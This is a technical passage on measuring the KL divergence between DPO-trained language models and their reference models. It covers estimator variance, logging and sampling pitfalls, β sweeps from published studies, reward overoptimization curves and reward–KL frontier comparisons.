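In practice the per-token sum usually wins, but the gain varies a lot. Re and colleagues measured the ratio of its variance to the Monte Carlo variance for several pairs of models, with responses of up to 256 tokens:

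| Trained model | Reference | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 after DPO for positive movie reviews | GPT-2 fine-tuned on movie reviews | 0.86 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | Tülu 3 8B before DPO | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B after SPPO, another preference method | Gemma 2 9B before SPPO | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B after a round of SPPO | The same model one round earlier | 0.06 to 0.11 |

A variance ratio of 0.86 is equivalent to drawing only 16% more samples, while a ratio of 0.06 is equivalent to drawing about 17 times as many. Monte Carlo had the lower variance on 1.5% of prompts across all the pairs, and on 12.3% of the Tülu 3 prompts. The per-token sum reduced variance most where the KL was small, probably because it averages over the next token but not over whole paths. When two models differ a lot, some responses reach prefixes where the models disagree strongly and others never do, and only more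 samples can average out that variation.

Subtracting a fitted multiple of N from the log-ratio, rather than N itself, gives a more reliable estimator. On the prompts where the per-token sum had done worse than Monte Carlo, this lowered the median variance ratio from 1.13 to 0.97.

For nearly the same GPT-2 experiment, Re and colleagues report standard deviations of 3.32 nats for Monte Carlo and 2.05 for the per-token sum, while Amini and colleagues report 0.16 and 0.11. The smaller numbers seem to describe an average over 512 prompts, since 3.32/√512 is about 0.15. A standard deviation is hard to interpret unless the paper states what was averaged.

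### k1, k2 and k3

Training code often stores only the log-probability of each sampled token, which rules out computing D_t. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators that need only the log-ratio ℓ of each sample:

k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2, k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ.

k1 is the Monte Carlo estimator. The average of k2 is close to the KL when the two distributions are close, but it is not equal to it. The added term in k3, e^(−ℓ) − 1, equals π_ref/π − 1. It averages to zero over samples from π, because weighting π_ref/π by π gives π_ref, which sums to 1. k3 is therefore unbiased. It is also never negative.

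Schulman tested the three estimators on two normal distributions with equal variance. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5 nats, k2 was 25% too high on average, and k3 had the lowest standard deviation.

The KL over a whole response is usually much larger than 0.5 nats, and at those values the ranking of the estimators reverses. In Schulman's setup, ℓ is normally distributed with mean K and variance 2K, where K is the true KL, so we can extend the test to any K. The mean of k2 is K + K²/2, and the variance of k3 is e^(2K) − 1 − 2K. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of a single sample, in nats.

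| True KL | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 ± 0.10 | 0.005 ± 0.007 | 0.005 ± 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 ± 1.0 | 0.63 ± 0.87 | 0.5 ± 0.85 |
| 2 | 2 ± 2.0 | 4 ± 4.9 | 2 ± 7.0 |
| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 60 ± 47 | 10 ± 22,000 |

If the sequence log-ratio is Gaussian, k3 has lower variance than k1 only when the KL is below about 0.63 nats. At 10 nats, k2 overestimates the KL by a factor of six, and k3 has too much variance to be useful.

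Language models show the same pattern. In the GPT-2 experiment, where the KL was about 6.7 nats, Re and colleagues found that k3 on whole responses had a standard deviation of 35.7 nats, against 3.3 for k1. Its average was also too low, at 6.47 nats against 6.69. Amini and colleagues found a similar shortfall, which they attribute to numerical instability. A sample that missed rare responses would also lower the average. For a typical response, ℓ is large, so e^(−ℓ) is almost zero and k3 is about ℓ − 1, which is one nat too low. The difference comes from rare responses to which the reference model gives far more probability than the trained model does, which in this experiment were negative movie reviews.

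k3 works much better when computed per token, because the KL at one token is typically a small fraction of a nat, and k3 has low variance in that range. The sum of per-token k3 values has the same expected value as the sum of D_t. Yao and colleagues describe the per-token version as the usual choice in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares groups of responses to the same prompt. Code for either version may use the name k3, but developers can tell them apart by checking whether the code exponentiates the log-ratio of one token or of the whole response.

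All of these estimators need tokens sampled from the trained model. The PyTorch documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, k3 estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL. k3 still returns a positive number in that case, so the mistake can't be detected from the output.

### Choices that change the number

A KL of 20 nats per response is 0.05 nats per token if responses have 400 tokens. The per-token figure also depends on how it is averaged. For a 100-token response with a log-ratio of 10 nats and a 1,000-token response with a log-ratio of 20 nats, dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.027 nats per token, while averaging the two per-token figures gives 0.06. If DPO makes responses longer, the KL per token can fall while the KL per response rises.

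**Length cap and end token.** Because every D_t is zero or more, a cap of 256 tokens gives the KL over the first 256 tokens, which is at most the full KL. The sum also has to include the end token. If the trained model stops at a position with probability 0.9 and the reference with probability 0.1, the KL there is 1.76 nats. A script that omits the end token would count only the cases where the model continues and get −0.22 nats.

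The KL estimate can be wrong if the samples are drawn with different settings from those used for scoring. For example, if the trained model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at every position and the reference gives each 0.5, the KL is 0.082 nats per token. A script that always picks the likelier token but scores with the original probabilities records 0.336, about four times as much. If the reference probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the KL is 0.154, but the same script records −0.251. Developers who plan to deploy at temperature 0.7 may want the KL at that temperature, which requires applying it to both models when scoring. With top-p filtering, the KL can be infinite because the filter may remove a token from the reference but keep it in the trained model.

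The KL is an average over prompts, and a model that has changed a lot on coding questions may have barely changed on poetry. An estimate from the training prompts may therefore not match one from held-out prompts. Both models must also receive identical tokens, as they did within each pair that Re and colleagues compared, using 512 prompts per pair.

The forward and reverse KL of the same model can be very different. If training reduces the total probability of one kind of response from 20% under the reference model to e^(−100), and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged, the reverse KL is 0.22 nats and the forward KL is 19.5 nats.

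*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that rounding can swamp the KL when two models are almost the same, as they are early in training. The terms of D_t have mixed signs and can be much larger than their sum, so small errors in them don't cancel. Amos instead averages k3 over the whole vocabulary, because its terms are never negative. But the formulas can overflow when the models differ a lot, so they suit only nearly equal models.

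Low numerical precision adds further noise to the estimate. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores a logit near 20 in steps of 0.125. If the rounding errors are independent, they alone add roughly 0.9 nats of noise to the log-ratio of a 300-token response. Re and colleagues sampled at 32-bit precision.

A complete report might read: "KL(π‖π_ref) = 20.0 ± 1.8 nats per response (95% interval), 256 held-out prompts, one response each, temperature 1, no filtering, 512-token cap, end token included."

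### What DPO training logs show

DPO software logs metrics that can be mistaken for a KL. TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, logs rewards/chosen and rewards/rejected. According to the *TRL documentation*, these are the average log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, multiplied by β. At β = 0.1, a logged value of −3 therefore means an average log-ratio of −30 nats.

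Other tools may scale their logged values differently. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* defines its logged margin as the average difference between the chosen and rejected rewards. In its sample log, those rewards are 0.0536 and 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215, but the printed margin is 0.0021. The loss, 0.6838, is too low for an average scaled margin of 0.0021, so the printed margin probably includes an extra factor of β.

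Even in the right units, these are averages over dataset responses, and the reverse KL is an average over the model's own. To see what the chosen average does measure, let p_w be the distribution that the preferred responses come from. Adding and subtracting log p_w gives

E_(y∼p_w)[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = KL(p_w‖π_ref) − KL(p_w‖π).

So the chosen average measures how much closer training has brought the model to the preferred responses. If the reference exactly matches the distribution of those responses, the first term is zero and the chosen average equals minus the forward KL, which is how Rafailov and colleagues interpret it.

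A real reference model never matches the distribution of preferred responses perfectly. If the reference is 15 nats from that distribution and the trained model is 18 nats from it, the average log-ratio is −3, but the forward KL need not be 3.

A more serious problem is that the logs can look normal when the reverse KL is large. For example, a healthy DPO model might have a KL of 2 nats, with an average log-ratio of +1 on preferred responses and −3 on rejected ones. Suppose a second model behaves identically 70% of the time, but the other 30% of the time it writes one particular response that is not in the dataset and has probability e^(−60) under the reference.

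The second model gives every dataset response 0.7 times the probability that the healthy one does, so every log-ratio drops by 0.36 nats. With β = 0.1:

| Quantity | Healthy model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Logged chosen reward | 0.100 | 0.064 |
| Logged rejected reward | −0.300 | −0.336 |
| Average pair margin (nats) | 4 | 4 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 2 | 18.8 |

The loss is also identical because the shift cancels in every pair. The odd response makes up 30% of the output and has a log-ratio of 58.8 nats (60 + log 0.3), so it contributes 17.6 nats to the KL. A few samples from the second model would reveal the problem.

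Reinforcement learning already produces such samples during training. *Lecture 10*, on the website for Lambert's RLHF Book, notes that practitioners watch the KL curve during training and that a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. DPO users can get a similar curve by pausing every few hundred steps to sample and score responses to, say, 64 fixed prompts.

### Rare responses with very large log-ratios

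A sample can also miss the responses with the largest log-ratios. Suppose one response in 200 contains text that is extremely unlikely under the reference model and has a log-ratio of 400 nats, while the rest average 8 nats with a standard deviation of 5. The true KL is 0.995 × 8 + 0.005 × 400, or about 10 nats, of which the rare responses contribute 2.

The chance of drawing none of the rare responses is 73% with 64 samples, 28% with 256 and 1% with 900. If 256 samples include none, the developer will probably report a KL near 8.0 ± 0.6, and the true value is far outside that interval. If they include one, the estimate will be about 9.5 ± 3.1, so the estimate looks more precise when the samples miss the rare responses.

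Repeating the measurement with the same number of samples may not reveal the error, because the repeat can easily miss the rare responses too. With 256 samples, a developer has at least a 95% chance of seeing a behavior only if it occurs in more than about 1.2% of responses.

The per-token sum helps only a little here. Suppose the drift always begins with a token that the trained model picks with probability 0.005 and the reference picks with probability 10^(−9). Then D_t at that position includes 0.005 × log(5,000,000), or about 0.08 nats, even in responses that don't drift. But the other 1.9 nats come from positions after the drift begins, which only drifting responses reach.

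Large negative log-ratios, by contrast, must be rare. A response sampled from the trained model has a probability of at most e^(−a) of being at least e^a times more likely under the reference. A log-ratio of −20 or below should therefore occur less than once in 480 million samples. If one turns up in a few hundred, the likely cause is a measurement mistake, such as using a different prompt template for each model or a sampling temperature other than 1.

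Large positive log-ratios have no such limit, so a small sample is more likely to underestimate the KL than to overestimate it. Developers should therefore look at the individual log-ratios as well as the average. If the top 1% of responses contribute a large share of the total, the estimate is unreliable and needs more samples. Reading those responses also shows what kind of text the model has drifted toward.

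## The KL that DPO runs reach at a given β

Several research groups have trained DPO models at a range of β values and estimated how far each one moved from its reference. The two most detailed sweeps, both from 2024, estimate the KL from samples of the trained model. They use TL;DR, a public dataset in which people compared short summaries of Reddit posts.

### A sweep over β and training time

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models of the T5 family with DPO, IPO and the other losses described in the third section. For each loss and each value of β, they started at the reference, trained for 20,000 steps and estimated the KL every 2,000 steps. (The paper gives the models 700 million parameters in one experiment and 110 million in another but calls both "Large", so one number is probably a mistake.)

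They first tracked the KL alongside the offline penalty, E[ρ²]/2, which is half the average squared margin on dataset pairs. Their main example uses IPO's squared loss, and DPO behaved similarly, with slightly larger swings in KL. The two quantities were closely related only when β was large. In that region the KL went from about 0.3 to 32 nats, while the penalty went from about 0.03 to 3.2. Each grew by a factor of 100, and the KL was ten times higher at both ends, although the paper describes the KL as varying an order of magnitude more than the penalty.

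The dataset pairs understated the drift. For pairs sampled from a model near its reference, the average of ρ²/4 is close to the KL, so a penalty of E[ρ²]/2 should be about twice the KL. Here the penalty was about a tenth of the KL, so the KL was roughly 20 times what the pairs implied. This figure is rough because it relies only on the ends of the two ranges.

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters, used it to relabel the whole dataset, and treated its judgments as the ground truth. They also trained a strong policy directly against this model, and scored every checkpoint, whether from DPO, IPO or another method, by how often the preference model rated the checkpoint's summaries above the strong policy's.

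For DPO, β = 100 kept the model so close to the reference that it never reached the best quality. At β = 0.01, the model easily reached KLs so large that its quality fell. Values near 1 worked best overall. The median KL over a run's checkpoints fell as β rose. It was about the same for all the losses at small β, but at large β it was lowest for the squared and truncated quadratic losses, higher for the hinge loss, and highest for DPO, the exponential loss and the Savage loss.

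A median over checkpoints does not show the effect of training time. When the researchers plotted every DPO checkpoint by KL and win rate, the points from neighboring values of β formed a single curve. Early in training, a run with a small β passes through KLs that a run with a larger β reaches later. Many combinations of β and training length can produce the same KL, although no single β covered the whole curve well.

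Every loss reached its best win rate at about the same KL, but the squared and truncated quadratic losses did so at a β of about 1 and most others at about 10. The expansion around the reference predicts that DPO needs only twice IPO's β, so curvature at the reference cannot fully explain this difference.

The best β also changed with the labels. When Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had Google's PaLM 2 model judge the results, nearly all the losses performed best with β between 0.1 and 1. One would expect this if people choose less consistently than the preference model, since noisier labels require a smaller β. But the judge and the opposing policy also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

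### Three losses at three model sizes

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run made one pass through 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 720 updates, with the same optimizer and learning rate. To evaluate each model, they sampled responses to 256 held-out prompts at temperature 1, with a cap of 512 tokens. They used these responses to estimate the KL and to measure how often GPT-4 preferred them to the summaries in the dataset.

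For all three losses, a smaller β led to a higher KL at the end of training. IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO at the same β, and SLiC was similar to DPO.

At the same β, the 1B model reached much higher KLs than the larger models, had lower win rates, and began to lose quality almost immediately. The 6.9B model kept more of its quality as the KL grew, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

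It is hard to tell why the smallest model drifted furthest. Each size has its own reference, so 20 nats from a 1B reference and 20 nats from a 6.9B reference are different changes. Rafailov and colleagues also used one learning rate for all sizes. They regressed the log-ratio on response length for samples from each model, which gives one clue. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1B model's log-ratios than in the larger models', and it explained more at small KLs. They hypothesize that a model relies more on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or must stay close to its reference.

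The loosely constrained runs peaked after 25% of the data (see the third section). This was only 180 updates into training, just after the 150-step learning-rate warm-up ended. If that was the first checkpoint, the true peak may have come even earlier.

Ordinary training metrics didn't reveal the later decline in quality. Within each model size, the win rate had no clear relationship to the DPO loss or to how accurately the implicit reward picked the preferred response. In a smaller test with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, quality also rose and then fell for both DPO and SLiC.

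### Why quality rises and then falls

Overoptimization is the fall in true quality as a policy moves further from the reference to optimize a learned objective. It happens because a learned reward is most accurate on common responses, and a policy far from the reference produces responses that used to be rare.

Suppose that nearly all of the reference model's responses have true rewards that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learned reward is exactly right for them. One response in 485 million (a probability of e^(−20)) is flawed. Its true reward is −5, but its learned reward is 10. The optimal policy for the learned reward then behaves as follows:

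| β | Flawed responses | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 1.44 | 1.42 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9% | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.95 | 1.17 | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 87% | 9.00 | −4.00 | 17.4 |

The learned reward rises in every row, but the true reward peaks near β = 0.6 and then falls sharply. At β = 1 the flawed response is too rare for its high learned reward to matter. Each reduction in β multiplies its probability by a larger factor than that of any common ordinary response, and by β = 0.4 it makes up most of the output. The implicit reward in DPO can be wrong about rare responses in the same way, and either longer training or a smaller β can move a DPO model toward them.

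Real curves fall more gently, presumably because there are many kinds of flawed responses and they take over at different points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described such curves for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) with the formula

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref).

R is the gain in gold reward, the quality measure that the experiment takes as the truth. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to data, and they depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it learned from. (The original calls them α and β, but that β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

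Setting the slope a − b − b·log d to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d*. Dividing R(d) by this maximum removes both constants:

R(d)/R(d*) = (d/d*)·(1 − log(d/d*)).

Every curve of this form therefore has the same shape once KL is measured relative to its value at the peak:

| KL relative to the KL at the peak | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
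| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 0% |

The curve is flat around the peak. A developer who stops at half the best KL loses 5% of the peak gain, while one who goes to four times the best KL loses 39%. Past 7.4 times the best KL, the model is worse than the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted this formula to their DPO, IPO and SLiC runs, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL. The data therefore support a single peak in win rate as d increases, but they aren't enough to establish that the logarithm belongs in the formula.

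There is a good theoretical reason for the square root. Let V be the variance of the reward over responses from the reference. When β is large, the optimal policy gains about V/β in average reward, and its KL is about V/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain ≈ √(2V·KL).

In the first section's three-response example, V is 0.36, and the formula predicts gains of 0.36, 0.71 and 1.29 at β = 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The actual gains are 0.36, 0.71 and 1.20.

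*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the best possible gain equals β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL, the identity from the first section, and presents this as disproving the √KL scaling. The two results agree near the reference model, where the forward and reverse KL are almost equal and β is proportional to 1/√KL, so the gain is about 2β·KL and therefore proportional to √KL. They can differ once the KL is large, as they do at β = 0.1 in the example. The √KL law is thus an approximation for small movements under an accurate reward, and any fall in quality has to come from errors in the learned reward.

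The formula also doesn't predict where the peak will be. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak must depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from, and that the law of Gao and colleagues doesn't specify this dependence. A developer with a new dataset has to train several models, measure their KL and quality, and then fit a and b.

### Comparing runs from different setups

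Judging by the 2024 sweeps, a smaller β usually gives a higher KL if the reference model, data, loss, optimizer and number of steps stay the same. But the KL measured at a given β in one setup does little to predict the KL at the same β in another.

Even within one setup, the ordering of KL by β depends on the optimizer. The T5 sweep used Adafactor and the Pythia sweep used RMSProp. Like Adam, both cancel most of the effect of β on update size, which probably explains why KL is ordered so consistently by β in both sweeps.

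Kruzhilov used plain SGD, which lacks this cancellation. On HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, the run with β = 0.01 was at first further from the reference than the run with β = 0.002. The β = 0.002 run overtook it only after the third epoch, as the single-pair calculation in the third section predicts. If KL were inversely proportional to β, the product of KL and β would have been constant across the sweep, but it grew by more than a factor of 100.

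The KL a run reaches also depends on the data. Kruzhilov's two runs with matching validation losses differed threefold in KL on the UltraFeedback dataset. On HelpSteer3, runs matched in the same way differed about tenfold.

Changes to the training method can raise or lower the KL at a fixed β. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on TL;DR for two epochs, with a reward model as the gold standard. At β = 0.01, standard DPO did best after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as its KL grew. Their variant weights each pair by how likely its two responses are under the current model relative to the reference, and caps the weight. At β = 0.01, it settled at a √KL of about 5.5 (a KL of about 30 nats), far below standard DPO. At β = 0.1, it ended at a higher KL than the other methods.

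Lee and colleagues also found that KL depended on the training method in Gemma 2 2B models trained at β values from 0.01 to 0.5. TR-DPO, a variant that updates the reference model during training, produced more KL than standard DPO.

The same β can also affect two models of the same size differently. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) compares versions of Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B trained on the same 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the same recipe. The table shows their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, in percent.

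| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

At β = 0.01 Mistral had its best score, while Tulu scored below its starting point. At β = 0.005 Tulu's output broke down entirely, but Mistral still scored well above its reference. Liu and colleagues didn't report the sequence-level KL, but they measured how Mistral's token probabilities changed on validation responses. As β fell, a growing share of tokens had probabilities very different from the reference. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run, so the runs in the table may also differ in training length.

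DPO can shift log-probabilities by thousands of nats even on a small dataset. *Less is More* (2025) describes a Mistral 7B model trained for two epochs on 6,000 selected UltraFeedback pairs at β = 0.01. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected responses from −600 to −4,600, so the average margin grew by about 3,000 nats. This is about ten times the 294 nats that would be optimal at this β if 95% of labelers agreed on every pair. The model answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens. Since these figures describe dataset responses, the reverse KL could have been much smaller.

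Published KL values are often hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Kruzhilov reports 0.83 nats per token, which would be about 250 nats for a 300-token response. Rafailov et al. and Nguyen et al. plot the square root of the KL per response. Song et al. report 45 and 69 nats per response for DPO. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots a KL measured on held-out preferred responses instead of the model's own samples, so the plotted value is not the reverse KL.

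There is less evidence on larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published in October 2026, still relies on the comparison of the 1B and 6.9B Pythia models for its claim that larger models overoptimize less under methods such as DPO. For RLHF with a separate reward model, it reports only a weak dependence on policy size, based on two sizes. A difference between the methods would make sense because in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy may learn a more accurate implicit reward.

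A result from a much larger model points the other way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to match the preferences of groups with different values, and β = 0.05 worked in every case but one. When trained on preferences for self-expression values, the 70B model collapsed into counting upward or repeating itself at the end of its responses, and it needed β = 0.2. The paper doesn't report the KL, and the two models come from different Llama releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. But the 70B model was stable at β = 0.05 on the other preference data, so the collapse depended on which preferences it learned as well as on β.

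## Building a reward–KL frontier: the 2023 sentiment experiment

The same β can lead to very different KLs, so researchers can't make DPO and PPO comparable by giving them the same β. The two coefficients weigh KL against rewards in different units, and many PPO setups have no fixed coefficient. Instead, the developer picks a target KL, and a controller raises the penalty when the measured KL is above the target and lowers it when below.

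Target KLs differ in scale between papers. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) lists PPO target KLs of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 for continuing movie reviews, while Rafailov and colleagues used targets of 3 to 12 on the same dataset a year later. If the smaller numbers are per token, 0.1 is 4.8 nats over the earlier 48-token continuations.

Comparing rewards alone doesn't work either. Suppose one model scores 0.90 with a KL of 2 nats and another scores 0.92 with a KL of 30 nats. The second has moved much further from the reference model, toward text that nobody has checked, and few developers would accept that for a gain of 0.02.

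Researchers therefore compare methods by their reward–KL frontiers, the best reward each method attains at each level of realized KL. They train several models with each method, plot KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, and look at the upper-left edge of each method's points.

### The ceiling on any frontier

When the reward is known, the exact solutions of the RLHF objective form a frontier that no method can beat. Let π* be the exact solution for some β, and let π be any policy whose KL is no larger than that of π*. Since π* maximizes reward minus β times the KL,

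E_π[r] ≤ E_π*[r] − β·(KL(π*‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)).

The difference in parentheses is zero or more, so π can't have a higher reward than π*.

For sentiment, this ceiling is easy to estimate. Suppose a classifier gives every positive review a reward of 1 and every negative review a reward of 0, and a share q of the reference model's reviews are positive. The exact solutions make positive reviews more common and change nothing else. Raising the positive share to p then costs

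KL = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

| Share of positive reviews after training | Minimum KL if q = 0.5 (nats) | Minimum KL if q = 0.4 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.92 |

Real classifiers give scores between 0 and 1, so a model can gain a little more reward by moving further from the reference model. But it can get nearly all the reward with a KL of less than one nat. If a model has a KL of 5 nats, most of that comes from changes the classifier doesn't reward, such as different vocabulary or repeated phrases. So on this task, the frontier mostly measures how little a method changes besides the sentiment.

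### The experiment

Rafailov and colleagues used the IMDb dataset of movie reviews. Each prompt was the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review, and the model had to continue it with positive sentiment. The reference policy was GPT-2-large after supervised fine-tuning on IMDb reviews. A publicly available sentiment classifier provided the gold reward. The researchers chose larger models than the usual defaults because the defaults wrote poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards.

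To build the preference data, they sampled four completions from the reference model for each of 25,000 prefixes, which gave six pairs per prefix and 150,000 pairs in total. In each pair, the preferred completion was the one the classifier gave a higher probability of being positive.

They compared DPO with several other methods:

- PPO with a learned reward model. The reward model started from GPT-2-large and trained for three epochs on the same pairs, and the researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.
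- PPO-GT, which trained directly on the classifier's scores. One version was off the shelf. The other normalized the rewards, used 1,024 samples per PPO step and had further tuning.
- Preferred-FT, which is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred completions.
- Unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred completions and lowers that of rejected ones, with a coefficient α on the second part.

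PPO, DPO and unlikelihood each had a setting that controlled how conservative the trained policy was. The researchers used target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO, β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO, and α values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for unlikelihood. Preferred-FT has no such setting, so they varied its random seed. The sweep had 22 runs. Four runs each for DPO, unlikelihood and three versions of PPO would account for 20 of them, which probably leaves two seeds of Preferred-FT.

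The researchers sampled from each model on test prompts every 100 training steps until convergence, recording the average reward and sequence-level KL each time. At their default batch size of 64, one pass through the pairs takes about 2,300 steps, so each DPO run produces about 23 points per pass.

DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, above PPO with a learned reward and both versions of PPO-GT.

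PPO-GT did worse than DPO even though it trained on the same scores that the researchers used for evaluation, while DPO saw only which completion in each pair scored higher. Errors in a learned reward therefore can't explain PPO-GT's worse result. The exact solutions for the classifier's reward are at least as good as any DPO model, so PPO-GT must not have reached the optimum for its own objective.

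DPO optimized better than PPO in these runs, but PPO may still be able to reach the same frontier. In the 2019 sentiment experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, longer training closed most of a similar gap.

### How far the result carries

The conditions were unusually good for DPO. Both completions in every pair came from the reference model, and the six comparisons per prefix connected all four completions. Public datasets often lack both features. The test prompts were the same kind of text as the training prompts. The desired behavior was also common in the data, because the reference model presumably writes many positive reviews without preference training. If good responses are rare under the reference, the pairs may not contain any.

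The labels had no noise because the completion that the classifier scored higher was always marked as preferred. DPO therefore had no finite optimum, and β affected the result only by changing how far the margins had grown when training stopped. The researchers plotted checkpoints from throughout training, so this may not have changed the frontier much, just as neighboring values of β traced one curve in the T5 sweep by Tang and colleagues.

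Noise-free labels also mean that DPO was not fitting the classifier's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with the classifier's probability as the reward, the largest possible reward gap is 1, so people would pick the higher-scoring review at most 73% of the time. The dataset instead recorded a certain win for every higher score, whether the two scores were 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO and PPO as optimizing the same objective, but the two methods used different rewards in that objective.

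The task was also small, with prompts a few words long and only one quality to optimize, which a classifier could measure. The continuations were short, so the KL had few tokens over which to accumulate. For summarization and dialogue, the researchers had no gold reward, so they compared win rates instead of frontiers. The frontier result therefore rests on this one task, and later comparisons on harder tasks have been less favorable to DPO.

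The comparison also depends on how well the researchers tuned PPO. They modified the off-the-shelf version to improve its performance, so its first settings were not good, and the plot doesn't show how much further tuning would have helped. They describe DPO as needing almost no tuning, which is a practical advantage but doesn't establish that DPO has a better frontier when both methods are at their best.

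### Replications on the same task

Several groups have repeated the sentiment experiment, but usually to compare a new variant with DPO, and most of them left out PPO.

One exception is *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which generalized DPO to penalties other than the reverse KL, such as the forward KL. At β = 0.1, its method had a better frontier than two versions of PPO that trained on the true reward with penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.3. This supports the 2023 sentiment result with fixed PPO coefficients instead of target KLs, but PPO's tuning could again explain the difference. The comparison may also depend on which KL is on the horizontal axis. A method that penalizes the forward KL may look inefficient when researchers plot its reward against the reverse KL, and a method that penalizes the reverse KL can look inefficient on a forward KL axis.

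Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, introduced ODPO, which changes the DPO loss on each pair to

−log σ(βρ − Δ).

The offset Δ in ODPO grows with the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. In the movie-review experiment, Δ is the logarithm of that gap. The reward ran from 0 to 0.5 for reviews the classifier called negative and from 1.5 to 2 for positive ones. A pair with one review of each kind has an offset between 0 and 0.69, while a pair of two positive or two negative reviews has an offset of −0.69 or lower. Near ties therefore push the model less than they do in DPO. Like DPO, ODPO has no finite optimum, because its loss still falls as ρ grows.

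The researchers trained models with DPO and ODPO at 14 values of β from 0.1 to 5 and sampled from each model with two seeds, which gave 28 points per method. They then measured each method's share of the Pareto front, the set of points that no other point beats on both reward and KL. ODPO's share was 100% with 5,000 preference pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000. But ODPO used the size of each reward gap, which DPO does not use, so part of its lead probably comes from this extra information.

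Their results also show how little β determines the KL. At the same values of β, the KL was about ten times larger with 10,000 pairs than with 7,500. They report that results varied considerably for β below 1 but were similar for β between 1 and 5.

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced TDPO, which adds a loss term limiting how much faster the model moves away from the reference model on rejected responses than on preferred ones. The paper ran DPO only at β = 0.1 and measured reward and KL every 100 steps, so each frontier came from the checkpoints of one setting. Both versions of TDPO reached higher rewards than DPO at the same KL. When the new term was made much stronger, the reward became hard to improve. A frontier from a single β can fairly summarize DPO if different values of β trace the same curve, but it covers only the KLs reached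 during that run.

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Chan and colleagues had GPT-4 propose new loss functions and tested the best ones on the sentiment task, sweeping β from 0.025 to 1. For DPO and for their main new loss, DiscoPOP, the KL was higher at β values of 0.5 and 1 than at small values, the opposite of what the RLHF objective implies. Models trained with small β may have moved away from the reference model more slowly, as happens under plain SGD, but the experiment didn't test this.

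Lu and colleagues plotted only models that converged, and DiscoPOP often didn't converge. At β = 0.01 it got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15, and at β values of 2.5 and 5 training collapsed. The frontier therefore shows what DiscoPOP can achieve but doesn't show how easily a developer could choose a bad β.

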